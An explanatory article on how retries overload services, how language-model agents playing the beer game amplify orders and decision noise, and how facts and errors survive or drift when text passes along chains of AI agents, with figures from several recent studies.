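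Retries can also keep an overload going after its cause has disappeared. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A short surge slows it down until callers stop waiting and try again. The service then spends much of its time on requests that callers have already abandoned, so almost nothing succeeds and the retries continue. When the surge ends, callers again make only 80 new requests a second, but if they try each one four times, the load is still 320.

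Engineers call this a metastable failure, and the flood of repeated requests a retry storm. At 80 requests a second, the service can be healthy or collapsed, depending on what happened earlier. To restore it, the operators may have to admit only 25 new requests a second, since 25 × 4 = 100. Shortage gaming differs because inflated orders collapse once supply returns, whereas a retry storm prevents supply from returning.

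The computing setting in *Worse Together* has a mild version of this feedback. When demand exceeds the rate limit, the scheduler interrupts jobs that are generating text and discards their unfinished output. Generating that output again uses tokens that could have completed other jobs.

### Limiting retries

The simplest repair is to let only one layer retry, which cuts the 64 requests to 4. A retry budget goes further by limiting retries to a fraction of new requests. With a budget of 10%, the service that normally receives 80 requests a second gets at most 88, which it can handle. If three layers each had such a budget, the load could still reach 80 × 1.1³, or about 106, so limiting retries to one layer still matters. Under these limits, some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt.

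With backoff, a program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Developers usually randomize the waits too, for the same reason they add random delays to scheduled jobs. Backoff works well for a brief overload but helps less in a long one, because new requests keep arriving and each still leads to four attempts, only spread over a longer time.

With an admission limit, the service itself rejects requests beyond its capacity before starting work on them. When 320 requests arrive in a second, it accepts 100 and completes them. Since only 80 new requests arrive each second, the backlog shrinks and the retries die down. Rejecting a request also uses some capacity, so the limit can fail if callers retry immediately.

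Language model agents make retries harder to count. An agent may rephrase a failed request or ask another agent to try, and a program that looks for identical requests would miss both. A cap on total calls for one task is cruder but harder to get around.

An admission limit also brings back the question of how to divide a scarce supply. If a service with five places holds a lottery among ten agents that send one request each, every agent has a 50% chance. If one agent sends four copies while the others still send one, its chance rises to about 90%. If all ten send four copies, each agent's chance falls to about 43%, because some agents win more than one place. A lottery among requests therefore rewards repetition, just as proportional sharing rewards inflated orders. Holding the lottery among users instead removes this incentive, because extra copies don't count.

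## AI agents running a simulated supply chain

The factory in the beer game can brew any amount, so players have no reason to inflate an order or send it twice. They only have to forecast, allow for the delay and choose a number each week. Researchers have given these decisions to language models to see whether they also produce the bullwhip effect. Because the agents pass quantities to each other, researchers can measure whether the swings widen from stage to stage.

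### Order variance in teams of language models

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) set up the game much as Croson and Donohue had for their students, with the same random demand of 0 to 8 cases a week. Each agent started with 12 cases in stock and tried to keep its own costs low. Each game lasted 20 weeks, and each team played 32 games.

Two of the teams used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, which answer fairly directly. The other two used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. All four teams produced the bullwhip effect. Order variance rose by 82.3% with DeepSeek-V3, 79.8% with DeepSeek-R1, 74.2% with GPT-4.1 and 74.3% with GPT-5.

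Jiang and colleagues don't say whether these increases apply to each step between stages or to the whole chain. If they apply to each step, variance grew by a factor of 5.3 to 6.1 from retailer to factory, about as much as among Croson and Donohue's students. If they apply to the whole chain, variance grew only about 20% at each step. The statistical test doesn't settle this, because it only counts how many of the 96 steps (three in each of 32 games) showed a rise.

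The reasoning models did reduce the overall size of the swings.

| Team | Average total cost | Median order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 13.9 |

GPT-5 lowered variance throughout the chain, with a median 40% below GPT-4.1's, but variance grew from earlier to later stages by almost the same percentage with both models.

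People who played the same game at two universities had median variances of 20.5 and 30.9, so a typical agent was only somewhat steadier than a typical person. The mean variances differed much more, at 29 to 58 for the agents and 1,148 and 8,434 for the people, because a few people placed extremely large orders.

Jiang and colleagues say the players know the pattern of demand, which should remove any reason to read a trend into a large order. However, the prompts they print don't include this pattern. If an agent didn't know demand would stay between 0 and 8, its overreaction is more understandable.

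Like human players, the agents also gave too little weight to beer in transit. In every team, an extra case on its way reduced the next order by less than an extra case in stock did. Jiang and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant but do not report its size, so it is unclear whether the agents underweighted beer in transit as much as the students did.

Jiang and colleagues also tried adding one reasoning model to a team of weaker ones. As the retailer, it helped a little. As the wholesaler, distributor or factory, it made orders vary more than in a team of only weaker models, and it lowered its own costs while raising the team's. They suggest that a later agent sees only orders that others have already distorted, and that better reasoning makes it react more strongly to the distortion, but they didn't test this separately. The agent had also been instructed to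 minimise its own costs.

Two conventional programs that learned the game by trial and error, without language models, also amplified orders. A simple fixed rule based on average recent sales showed no statistically significant amplification.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that gave five models five kinds of inventory problem. The simplest is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller decides how many newspapers to buy for the day. If a paper costs $1 and sells for $4, an unsold paper loses $1 and a missed sale loses $3, so the seller should buy enough to meet demand on 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of days. People tend to order too close to average demand. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite largely avoided this bias, but Zhao and colleagues call the models' results on the bullwhip effect disappointing. Evidently, a model can be good at placing a single order without being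 good at ordering every week in a chain, where each order changes the conditions for the next.

### Thirty games with the same customers

A language model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random choice causes decision noise, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

To find out how much this matters, Long and colleagues had teams of agents play the same 25-week game 30 times, with the same instructions and the same single jump in customer demand as in Sterman's game.

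| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost, as a share of the average | Most expensive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |

The worst game with GPT-5 mini cost more than twice the average, although nothing about the game had changed. Qwen-3 4B had the lowest and steadiest costs of the three models, though it is small, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

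Consistency is useful only if the decisions are good. In a 20-week version of the game, supply chain costs under the older GPT-4o mini varied by just 13%, but they averaged 7,093, more than twice the average for the student teams used for comparison.

These results are less favorable than those in an earlier *Harvard Business Review* article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* reported that systems using models like GPT-5 and Llama 4 "overcame the bullwhip effect".

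The later paper introduces the term agent bullwhip for the growth of differences between runs. To measure it, Long and colleagues calculate the variance of each stage's order in each week across the 30 games. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one stage to the next in the same week, or from one week to the next at the same stage.

Suppose the retailer's order in week 15 is 7, 8 and 9 cases in three games, and the wholesaler's is 4, 8 and 12. The variances across the games are about 0.67 and 10.7, a 16-fold increase in one step. The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured across the weeks of a single game. A team whose orders swung wildly from week to week but were identical in every game would have a large ordinary bullwhip effect and no agent bullwhip.

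In the games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs. The wholesaler's differed much more, and the distributor's and the factory's differed the most. The spread at each stage also widened as the game went on. An unusual order in week 3, for example, changes an agent's stock for several weeks. The agent then faces a different situation from the one it faces in other runs, and new random variation in its orders adds to the spread.

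The growth in run-to-run variance from stage to stage shows that decision noise makes later stages less predictable, but it doesn't prove a gain above 1, because accumulation alone would also produce it. The definition of agent bullwhip covers both amplification and accumulation. Changing one order in half the games and following the difference along the chain would distinguish the two, but neither Long and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report doing this.

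### Separating demand from decisions

In a real supply chain, customers' purchases would vary as well. Long and colleagues therefore split the variance of an order into two parts:

variance of an order = demand part + decision part

The demand part measures how much the agent's average order changes when customer demand changes. The decision part is the variance in the agent's orders between runs with the same customer demand.

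For example, suppose customers follow one of two equally likely patterns, and the wholesaler's order in week 10 averages 6 cases under the first and 10 under the second. The variance of these two averages is 4, which is the demand part. Suppose also that each order is 3 cases above or below its average, depending on the run. This adds a decision part of 3² = 9, for a total variance of 13. A perfect forecast of customer behaviour would not reduce the decision part.

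Long and colleagues call it the decision bullwhip when the part of the variance that comes from the agents' decisions grows along the chain. Customers behaved the same way in all 30 of their games, so all the variance between games came from the agents' decisions. But customer demand jumped from 4 to 8 cases in week 5, and the agents might have overreacted to that jump differently each time.

To rule this out, Long and colleagues ran more games in which customers bought 4 cases every week. The orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer but more at later stages and in later weeks. Croson and colleagues had found that human players also destabilize a supply chain when demand is constant.

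### How fast decision noise can grow

Long and colleagues also prove how quickly the two parts would grow if agents followed a version of the order-up-to rule. Each agent forecasts by exponential smoothing, giving the latest incoming order a weight of λ. Its target is θ times the forecast, plus a random error that represents decision noise. Usually θ is the number of weeks the target has to cover, the lead time plus one. One stage then multiplies the variance of unrelated weekly orders by

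Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With a lead time of two weeks, θ is 3. If the latest order has a weight of λ = 0.2, then

Γ = 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6

A single extra case shows where this comes from. It raises the forecast by 0.2 and the target by 0.6, so the agent orders 1.6 cases more than usual. As the forecast drifts back to normal over the following weeks, the agent orders 0.12 cases fewer than usual, then 0.096 fewer, and so on, until it has made up for the extra 0.6. The squares of these deviations, 1.6² + 0.12² + 0.096² + …, add up to 2.6. With θ = 2 and λ = ⅓, the formula gives the variance ratio of 2.87 for the shop that forecast by exponential smoothing.

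For demand, the theorem states that after k stages the variance of orders is at least Γᵏ times the variance of customers' purchases. Decision noise differs because every agent adds some. An agent that sets its target 3 cases too high one week orders 3 cases too many, then 3 too few the next week when the target returns to normal. Its noise therefore enters its orders with twice the variance of the original error, and every later stage multiplies it. If all agents are equally noisy, with an error variance of σ², then

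decision part after k stages ≥ 2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

The table shows these lower bounds for Γ = 2.6 when the agents' errors and customers' purchases each have a variance of 1. The last column shows what accumulation alone would produce, with each stage passing on the noise it receives without amplifying or reducing it.

| Stage | Demand part | Decision part | Decision part from accumulation alone |
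|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesaler | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Distributor | 17.6 | 20.7 | 6 |
| Factory | 45.7 | 55.9 | 8 |

Most of the noise at the factory in this example comes from amplification, but that depends on how strongly the forecasts react to changes in demand. If λ is only 0.02, Γ falls to about 1.12, and variance from demand grows by a factor of only 1.6 over four stages. Variance from decisions still reaches 9.6, of which accumulation alone accounts for 8. Long and colleagues conclude that decision noise may be the main problem in chains with steady forecasts. A company that had stopped its managers from overreacting could therefore make its orders unstable again by replacing those managers with noisy agents.

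To simplify the problem, the proof assumes that lead times are fixed and the rule is linear, so an agent with too much stock places a negative order, in effect returning beer. It also assumes that customers' purchases are independent from week to week, and that the agents' errors are independent from week to week, of one another and of demand. Four agents built on the same language model may well make the same mistake at the same time, so their errors would not be independent of one another. The rule also counts every case in transit, which the agents in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues did not. Long and colleagues use the rule to show how noise can build up, and don't claim that language models follow it.

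The model explains less well why the spread widens over time. Long and colleagues prove that run-to-run variance at a given stage never falls from one week to the next. But with θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, nearly all of the increase happens by the fifth week, even at the factory. Any substantial growth later in a 25-week game must come from something the linear model leaves out, such as suppliers running short or agents losing track of their orders.

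### Taking a vote

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. Neither vote reduced the spread between games, and extreme orders remained. Using the median answer gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the agents lack a sound ordering rule. An agent that overreacts to a backlog, or ignores beer in transit, will make the same mistake in most of its 100 answers, so the vote will select a mistaken order.

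This explains why voting doesn't improve the orders, but not why the games still differ, since an agent that applied the same bad rule every time would place the same bad orders in all 30 games. The theorem doesn't explain the differences either, because in the linear model, cutting the variance of every agent's errors to a tenth also cuts the decision part at the factory to a tenth.

Close votes are a possible explanation. Suppose an agent in a given situation answers "8 cases" 55% of the time and "20 cases" 45% of the time. A vote among 10 answers would still result in 20 cases about 38% of the time, and a vote among 100 would do so about 16% of the time. A 25-week game with four agents contains 100 decisions, so a few close votes early on could be enough to make two games diverge. The agents would then face different stock levels, and even perfectly consistent decisions would not make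 the games converge again. Data on how evenly the agents' votes split would show whether this happened.

### A spending cap

A cruder remedy worked better. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order it could not afford. In the 20-week game, this cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It also reduced the variation in Llama's costs between runs from 46% of the average to 37%. Costs fell by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which rarely needed restraining.

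The cap keeps an agent's most excessive orders from reaching the next stage, though it doesn't improve the agent's judgement. If an agent can afford 20 cases, the next stage receives an order for 20 whether the agent wanted 30 or 300. The gain is zero above the limit, but below it the agent amplifies as much as before, so a cap suits models whose main fault is an occasional enormous order.

The budget has to leave room for real growth in demand. An agent whose budget covers only 6 cases a week when customers want 8 will fall further behind every week. Experimenters who know the game's demand pattern can easily choose the right limit, but the choice is harder in a business where sales might double.

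### Training together and training apart

Long and colleagues got their best results by training Qwen-3 4B on the beer game itself. They let the model play a group of games and compared the costs. Decisions that led to lower costs than the group average became more likely, and those that led to higher costs became less likely. Customers bought random amounts during training, with averages between 5 and 20 cases a week, so the model couldn't simply memorise the test, in which demand jumps from 4 to 8.

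Training reduced the average cost of a 25-week game from 1,585 to 952. The variation between runs fell from 26% of the average to 13%, and the cost of the most expensive of the 30 games fell from 2,847 to 1,353. Every agent ordered fewer than 100 cases each week, even without a spending cap, and the spread in orders almost disappeared from the plots. Training therefore corrected much of what had looked like unavoidable randomness.

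A copy of the trained model ran each of the four stages and saw only the information available at that stage. The agents learned to coordinate during training, when they shared a single model that was updated using the experience of all four.

Independent companies might not want to pool their data like this, so Long and colleagues also trained four separate models, one for each stage, each learning only from its own stage's costs. Orders varied slightly less than without training, but extreme orders remained, and the four agents did not learn to coordinate as the shared model had.

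An obvious explanation is that separately trained agents learn to save money at their neighbours' expense. Suppose a retailer suddenly orders 40 extra cases as a cushion. Each case costs the retailer 50 cents a week to store, while the wholesaler loses a dollar a week for every case it cannot deliver. The retailer's training doesn't include the wholesaler's loss. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar without any training, when a stronger agent at a later stage lowered its own costs but raised the team's.

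But selfish rewards cannot fully explain the failure, because the most successful training used them too. Long and colleagues tried four ways of rewarding the shared model, two of them based on the total cost of the chain. The version that worked best, and produced the results above, scored each decision by the agent's own later costs.

The two setups differed in whether the agents shared a model. If a shared model learns to place sudden large orders as the retailer, it also has to fill them as the wholesaler, and the resulting costs discourage it from placing them. A separate retailer model never has to fill those orders. It also learns from only a quarter as many decisions, while the other three models keep changing their behaviour as they learn. Training four separate models on the cost of the whole chain would help to show how much it mattered that each agent was rewarded for reducing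 only its own costs.

A supply chain can still amplify orders when every stage shares the same model. One of the conventional programs that Jiang and colleagues trained used the same parameters at all four stages and rewarded each stage for its own profit, and it amplified orders.

### The student teams and the choice of models

Long and colleagues report that their best team of agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with human teams. The human teams were 11 groups of Georgia Tech students who played for 20 weeks. Their average cost was 3,207, which excludes a twelfth team whose cost was 208,920.

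Four teams with high costs raise even this average, and the median team spent only 1,735. GPT-5 mini, without any help, averaged 2,142, which is 33% below the students' average but 23% above their median. The best agents, which had a spending cap and could see customer demand, averaged 652. They beat every student team, but their costs were 62% below the students' median, compared with 80% below the students' average. The comparison for 25 weeks is weaker still because it is based on six teams.

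It is also unclear which model achieved these results. In the text, Long and colleagues credit Qwen-3 4B with costs 77% below the students' average, but their appendix lists the matching cost, 728, under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older and smaller model. The uncertainty extends to the 30-game analysis, the voting test and the training, which all used the model identified in the text as Qwen-3 4B. The appendix also lists the same cost, 7,093, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which may be a copying error.

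Small changes to the instructions could matter more than Long and colleagues conclude. They replaced the general goal of minimising total costs with a more specific one, to minimise a weighted average of backlog and storage costs, and call the effect on the more advanced models negligible. But in their appendix, costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for the Qwen model, and fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. Results varied so much between runs that some of this could be chance.

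The same kind of model can also do well in one experiment and badly in another. The DeepSeek-R1 team had the lowest costs of the four that Jiang and colleagues tested, but a version of the model used by Long and colleagues broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

GPT-5, which is no longer new, is the strongest model for which these studies measured order variance along a whole chain. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 in the beer game, alongside DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. But the language model played only the retailer, fixed rules ran the other three stages, and the score was the total cost. Such a test can show whether a model orders sensibly, but not whether several models in a row make one another's swings in orders worse.

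Yang and colleagues' comparison of nine methods shows how much depends on the way a developer uses a model. In one method, several copies of the model discuss each decision before agreeing on an answer. This method had the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3, at 19,400, and the highest with GPT-4.1, at 54,700.

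## What happens to errors in text passed between agents

In the beer game, an experimenter can measure how much a distortion has grown by subtracting one order from another. Text can't be subtracted, so researchers have measured its errors less directly, such as by counting how many known facts survive or comparing two runs that differ in a single planted mistake. Their results seem to conflict. In some chains of agents nearly every fact survives, while in others a news story is unrecognisable after ten rounds. Differences in what the agents had to do with the text, and in what they could see besides the last message, explain much of this apparent conflict.

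### Twelve facts and six handoffs

In the simplest test, the agents only pass on a message. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, used a program to write briefs that each contained twelve invented facts about a job, such as who was in charge, how many days were left and which step was forbidden. The first agent wrote out the brief again in full, and each of the next five saw only the message from the agent before it. After every handoff, a strong language model answered twelve questions about the message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

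When DeepSeek-V4-Flash played all six agents, at least 97.3% of the facts were still present at the end, whatever the format of the messages. Most of the small loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief into the required format. Zeng also had each agent identify the most urgent part of the job before passing the message on, to test whether extra work made copying less accurate. The messages became 24% to 53% longer, but the share of facts remaining changed by less than 2 percentage points.

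Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse. After six handoffs, between 61% and 82% of the facts remained, depending on which of five formats Zeng used. Free prose had no rules, while instructed prose came with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. JSON, a notation that programs can read, sorted the facts under six fixed headings. The key-value format put each fact on its own labelled line, and the triple format split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object.

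| Format (small model) | Facts left after one handoff | Facts left after six |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed prose | 96% | 82% |
| JSON | 80% | 75% |
| Key-value lines | 77% | 62% |
| Triples | 82% | 61% |

Free prose lost 22 points between the first handoff and the sixth, more than any other format in the table. JSON lost a fifth of the facts at the first handoff, because the small model was bad at sorting a prose brief under headings. After that it lost very little, perhaps because every remaining fact had a fixed place where the next agent could find it. At these rates, JSON would overtake instructed prose after nine or ten handoffs, though Zeng did not run chains that long. With the strong model, the choice of format hardly mattered, and instructed prose kept every fact in messages about a quarter shorter than the JSON ones.

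The small model's losses look like accumulation, and explaining them doesn't require one lost fact to cause the loss of another. If each agent after the first drops about 3.2% of the facts it receives, five of them keep 0.968⁵, or about 85%, which is enough to lower the share of facts kept in instructed prose from 96% to 82%.

### One wrong name

Falling counts do not show what happens to a particular error, so Zeng planted one. After the third handoff, a program changed the name of the person in charge, for example from Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. The chain then split into two branches of three more agents each, one passing on the altered message and the other the unaltered message. Measuring gain requires this comparison because the branches start with only one difference between them.

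Zeng did this only with the small model, and only in the 164 of 200 chains where the right name had survived that far. Three handoffs later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The right name survived at about the same rate in the unaltered branches, 86% to 100%.

The other eleven facts did about equally well in both branches, so the wrong name apparently did not lead to further errors. That is a gain of about 1, or slightly less counting the chains that dropped the name. For free prose, the margin of error allows an extra loss of up to 13 percentage points among the other eleven facts, or about 1.4 facts, which would put the gain above 2. For JSON, it allows no extra loss.

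A wrong name is also a special case. Nothing else in the brief depended on who was in charge, so the error could not cause others. Nothing contradicted it either, so no agent could correct it. The invented price of a charging station in the bus pipeline is different, because the analyst agent later multiplies it. Zeng acknowledges that an error might spread when other facts depend on it, but did not test any errors of this kind.

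### A hundred rounds of translation

Translation is a harder test because an agent has to rewrite every sentence. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times, with each round starting from the English text produced by the previous one.

One news item, translated repeatedly through Thai, began as a report that a lorry driver had been fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation, the car in the story was only damaged. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 and a large rock had forced cars off the road. After fifty, there had been an explosion and the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation.

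On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost correct statements about four and a half times as fast when translating through Thai as through French, and for Mistral 7B the difference was slightly larger. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little Thai in training. In the hardest chains, which mixed both models and went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, the share of correct statements fell to 5.4% after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred. Nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds because few correct statements remained after that.

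The loss also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. With the temperature close to zero, chains through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, presumably because they had reached wording that came back from French unchanged. At the highest temperature tested, the texts kept drifting. Prompts that forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail slowed the loss, much as the instruction to copy exactly helped Zeng's small model.

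Errors accumulate in these chains, but it is uncertain whether the chains also amplify them, because Mohamed and colleagues followed whole texts and did not compare runs with and without a particular error. The change from a fine to compensation may have been a new mistranslation, or an earlier mistake may have led to it, since fining a bus makes less sense than paying compensation for one.

### Drift towards preferred kinds of text

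An older experiment shows that a chain can make texts more alike while distorting each one. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) sent 20 texts by human writers through chains of 50 agents. Every agent in a chain had the same task, either rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it or continuing it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the resulting texts were, but did not check whether they were true.

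Texts that started out very different tended to end up alike. Perez and colleagues call the point that the texts approach an attractor, and they located it by fitting a straight line:

final value = constant + s × starting value

In effect, s is the gain of the whole chain. When s is between −1 and 1, the difference between any two texts shrinks as they pass through the chain. This held for every model, task and property tested.

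Suppose s is 0.2 and the constant is 400 characters. A text of 2,000 characters comes out at 800, and one of 1,000 comes out at 600. The difference between them shrinks from 1,000 characters to 200, but the longer text loses 1,200 characters. The chain removes most of the difference whether the extra 1,000 characters were a mistake or the point of the story, so a gain below 1 helps only when the difference is an error.

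The pull towards an attractor was strongest when agents had to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase it, so agents with a lot of freedom will tend to produce the same kind of text whatever they receive. The models in the experiment, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are out of date, and newer models probably have different attractors.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, criticises experiments of this sort because their agents only paraphrase and have no lasting memory. It lists the decay of messages in the telephone game among the results that vanished or reversed under a stricter design. This is a serious objection to using such chains to study human rumours, but it matters less for software, where many agents do begin each job without a memory and rewrite whatever they receive.

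### Rewriting for a purpose

Most agents in a working pipeline evaluate, condense or calculate. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) built a chain of agents in which a collector wrote a neutral report on a political claim, an evaluator assessed the report, and a decider, which saw only the evaluator's text, rated how true the claim was.

To follow the information through the chain, Fernandez used a program that turns each text into a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. The claims had correct ratings from professional fact-checkers, so Fernandez could measure the distance between the average points for different ratings. When that distance shrinks, claims that deserve different ratings have started to look alike.

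The collector's rewriting left the distance almost unchanged, as did an evaluator that only forwarded the report. A critical evaluator reduced it by 10%. In similar tests, the reduction was 28% for film reviews and 9% for descriptions of emergency patients. The final ratings also bunched together. When Fernandez used GPT-4.1 mini and put in equal numbers of claims with each of five ratings, 90% came out as "half-true" or "barely-true".

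An evaluator told to look for signs of credibility had the opposite effect and increased the distance by 45%. A difference between messages can therefore grow when an agent rewrites them. But the claims deserved different ratings, so this is not a case of an error growing. The ratings were still unbalanced, because the decider now leaned towards "mostly-true" and "true".

Singh and Pawar (2026) found in *The Hallucination Snowball* that an error also becomes harder to detect as agents rewrite it from a bare figure into a calculation and then into prose.

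### Agents that see the original prompt

In these chains, only the first agent read the source, and each later agent worked only from the message before it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) instead gave every agent the original prompt and everything that earlier agents had written. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single claims and scored each claim between 0 and 1, with higher scores for claims with less factual support. An answer's hallucination score is the average of its claim scores.

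In the three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues also traced individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Brought closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| Error kept | 21.3% |
| Error made worse | 7.3% |
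| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Correct claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

More than half of the claims improved, which accounts for most of the fall in the hallucination score. Deleting doubtful claims probably lowered the score too, even if some of them were true. The loss of those true claims, together with the spoiled claims, may explain why accuracy slipped.

The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 probably overstates the improvement due to the chain. The three models' averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. For instance, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect Llama's lower score on this measure rather than the chain.

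A separate comparison of six orders helps to distinguish the two explanations. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it came first. The same model scored about 20% lower when given two earlier answers. This is still attenuation, but much weaker than the 36% the main result suggests.

An agent that has the prompt can answer the question itself and compare its answer with the earlier ones. Zeng's agents had no question to answer or brief to check. However, Jamshidi and colleagues did not run the same chains without the prompt, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from seeing the prompt. The earlier answers also came from different models, which may not make the same mistakes.

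### Predicting a system from its agents

If gains multiply along a chain, we should be able to test each agent separately and calculate how the whole system will respond to an error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea.

Yu and colleagues ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how much the two runs differed in what each agent received and in what it wrote. From many such pairs, they estimated how differences in earlier messages combine into a difference in an agent's input, and how much of that difference reaches its output. To predict the result for a new question, they started with the planted error and worked through the agents in order, using each predicted output as part of the next input.

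Suppose an error in the bus pipeline changes the researcher agent's input by 0.5, and 80% of this difference reaches the findings. The findings then differ by 0.4. The analyst agent passes on half of that, so the analysis differs by 0.2. The writer agent reads both texts, and each contributes with a weight of one half:

difference in the writer's input = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

If 90% of this reaches the report, the report differs by 0.27, and the gain of the whole system is 0.27 ÷ 0.5 = 0.54. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives the same answer. The direct path from researcher to writer contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the path through the analyst contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18.

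The full method replaces each of these numbers with a table, because it scores four kinds of error separately and one kind can turn into another. A wrong date, for example, may lead the next agent to invent an event that fits it.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on new questions, using three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents. They used it to rank the test conditions by how strongly an error should affect the final answer, then compared this ranking with the observed one. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A simpler method that ignored the agents between the planted error and the final answer averaged 0.47. Testing agents one at a time therefore reveals a good deal about which systems are fragile.

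The method is much worse at predicting how large the final difference will be. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simpler method did almost as well, at 0.25 to 0.26. If a difference of 0.5 enters a system and the method predicts 0.4 at the end, the true figure could easily be 0.6, so the method cannot reliably be used to determine whether a system shrinks or amplifies a difference. It also cannot represent errors that cancel, because it treats every difference as positive. If two researcher agents misjudge a price in opposite directions, the predicted error grows, even though their mistakes might offset each other in the report.

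A related calculation tries to trace a failure back to the agent that caused it. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, then subtracted the damage that each agent had inherited from earlier ones. The remaining damage identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when they considered only how much each agent's work had changed.

### The same error in every agent

Yu and colleagues also measured how often the systems answered correctly. When they gave false information to a single agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When they put the same false information into input shared by several agents, it fell by 16 to 27 points. In one workflow with densely connected agents, accuracy dropped from 38% to 8%. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but it still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow.

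When only one agent is misinformed, its neighbours can correct or outvote it. When they all start from the same false statement, their agreement looks like confirmation. Part of the gap in accuracy may also arise because a shared error enters the system several times. In either case, the lower accuracy shows that errors remained which would otherwise have cancelled out or been corrected, not that any agent enlarged them.

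This complicates the lesson from Jamshidi and colleagues. Access to a common source lets agents correct one another's mistakes if the source is right, but gives them all the same mistake if it is wrong.

Errors can also spread from agent to agent. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how one false statement reaches more and more agents when they adopt it faster than they correct it. The error itself may stay the same size as it spreads.

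### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What later agents saw | Their task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, strong model | Previous message | Copy | Almost no loss |
| Zeng, small model | Previous message | Copy | Facts lost at each step, planted error persisted |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Previous text | Translate or rephrase | Errors accumulated |
| Perez and colleagues | Previous text | Rephrase or write freely | Differences between texts shrank |
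| Fernandez | Previous text | Evaluate | Differences shrank or grew with the instructions |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Prompt and all earlier answers | Improve the answer | Errors shrank on average |
| Yu and colleagues | Question and earlier messages | Answer a question | Small effect of one error, large effect of a shared one |

Model strength explains the gap between the first two rows, which used the same task and messages. It may also explain part of the damage in the translation chains, whose models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. A current model would probably keep a news story intact for much longer, especially when translating through French.

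The task matters as well as the model's strength, because even a strong model can lose information if it is asked to change the text. Zeng says the good result applies only to faithful copying, and attributes the steep collapse in accuracy in some other multi-stage pipelines to stages that transform what they receive. The political fact-checking chain supports this view, because evaluators in the same position kept or lost the distinctions between claims depending on their instructions.

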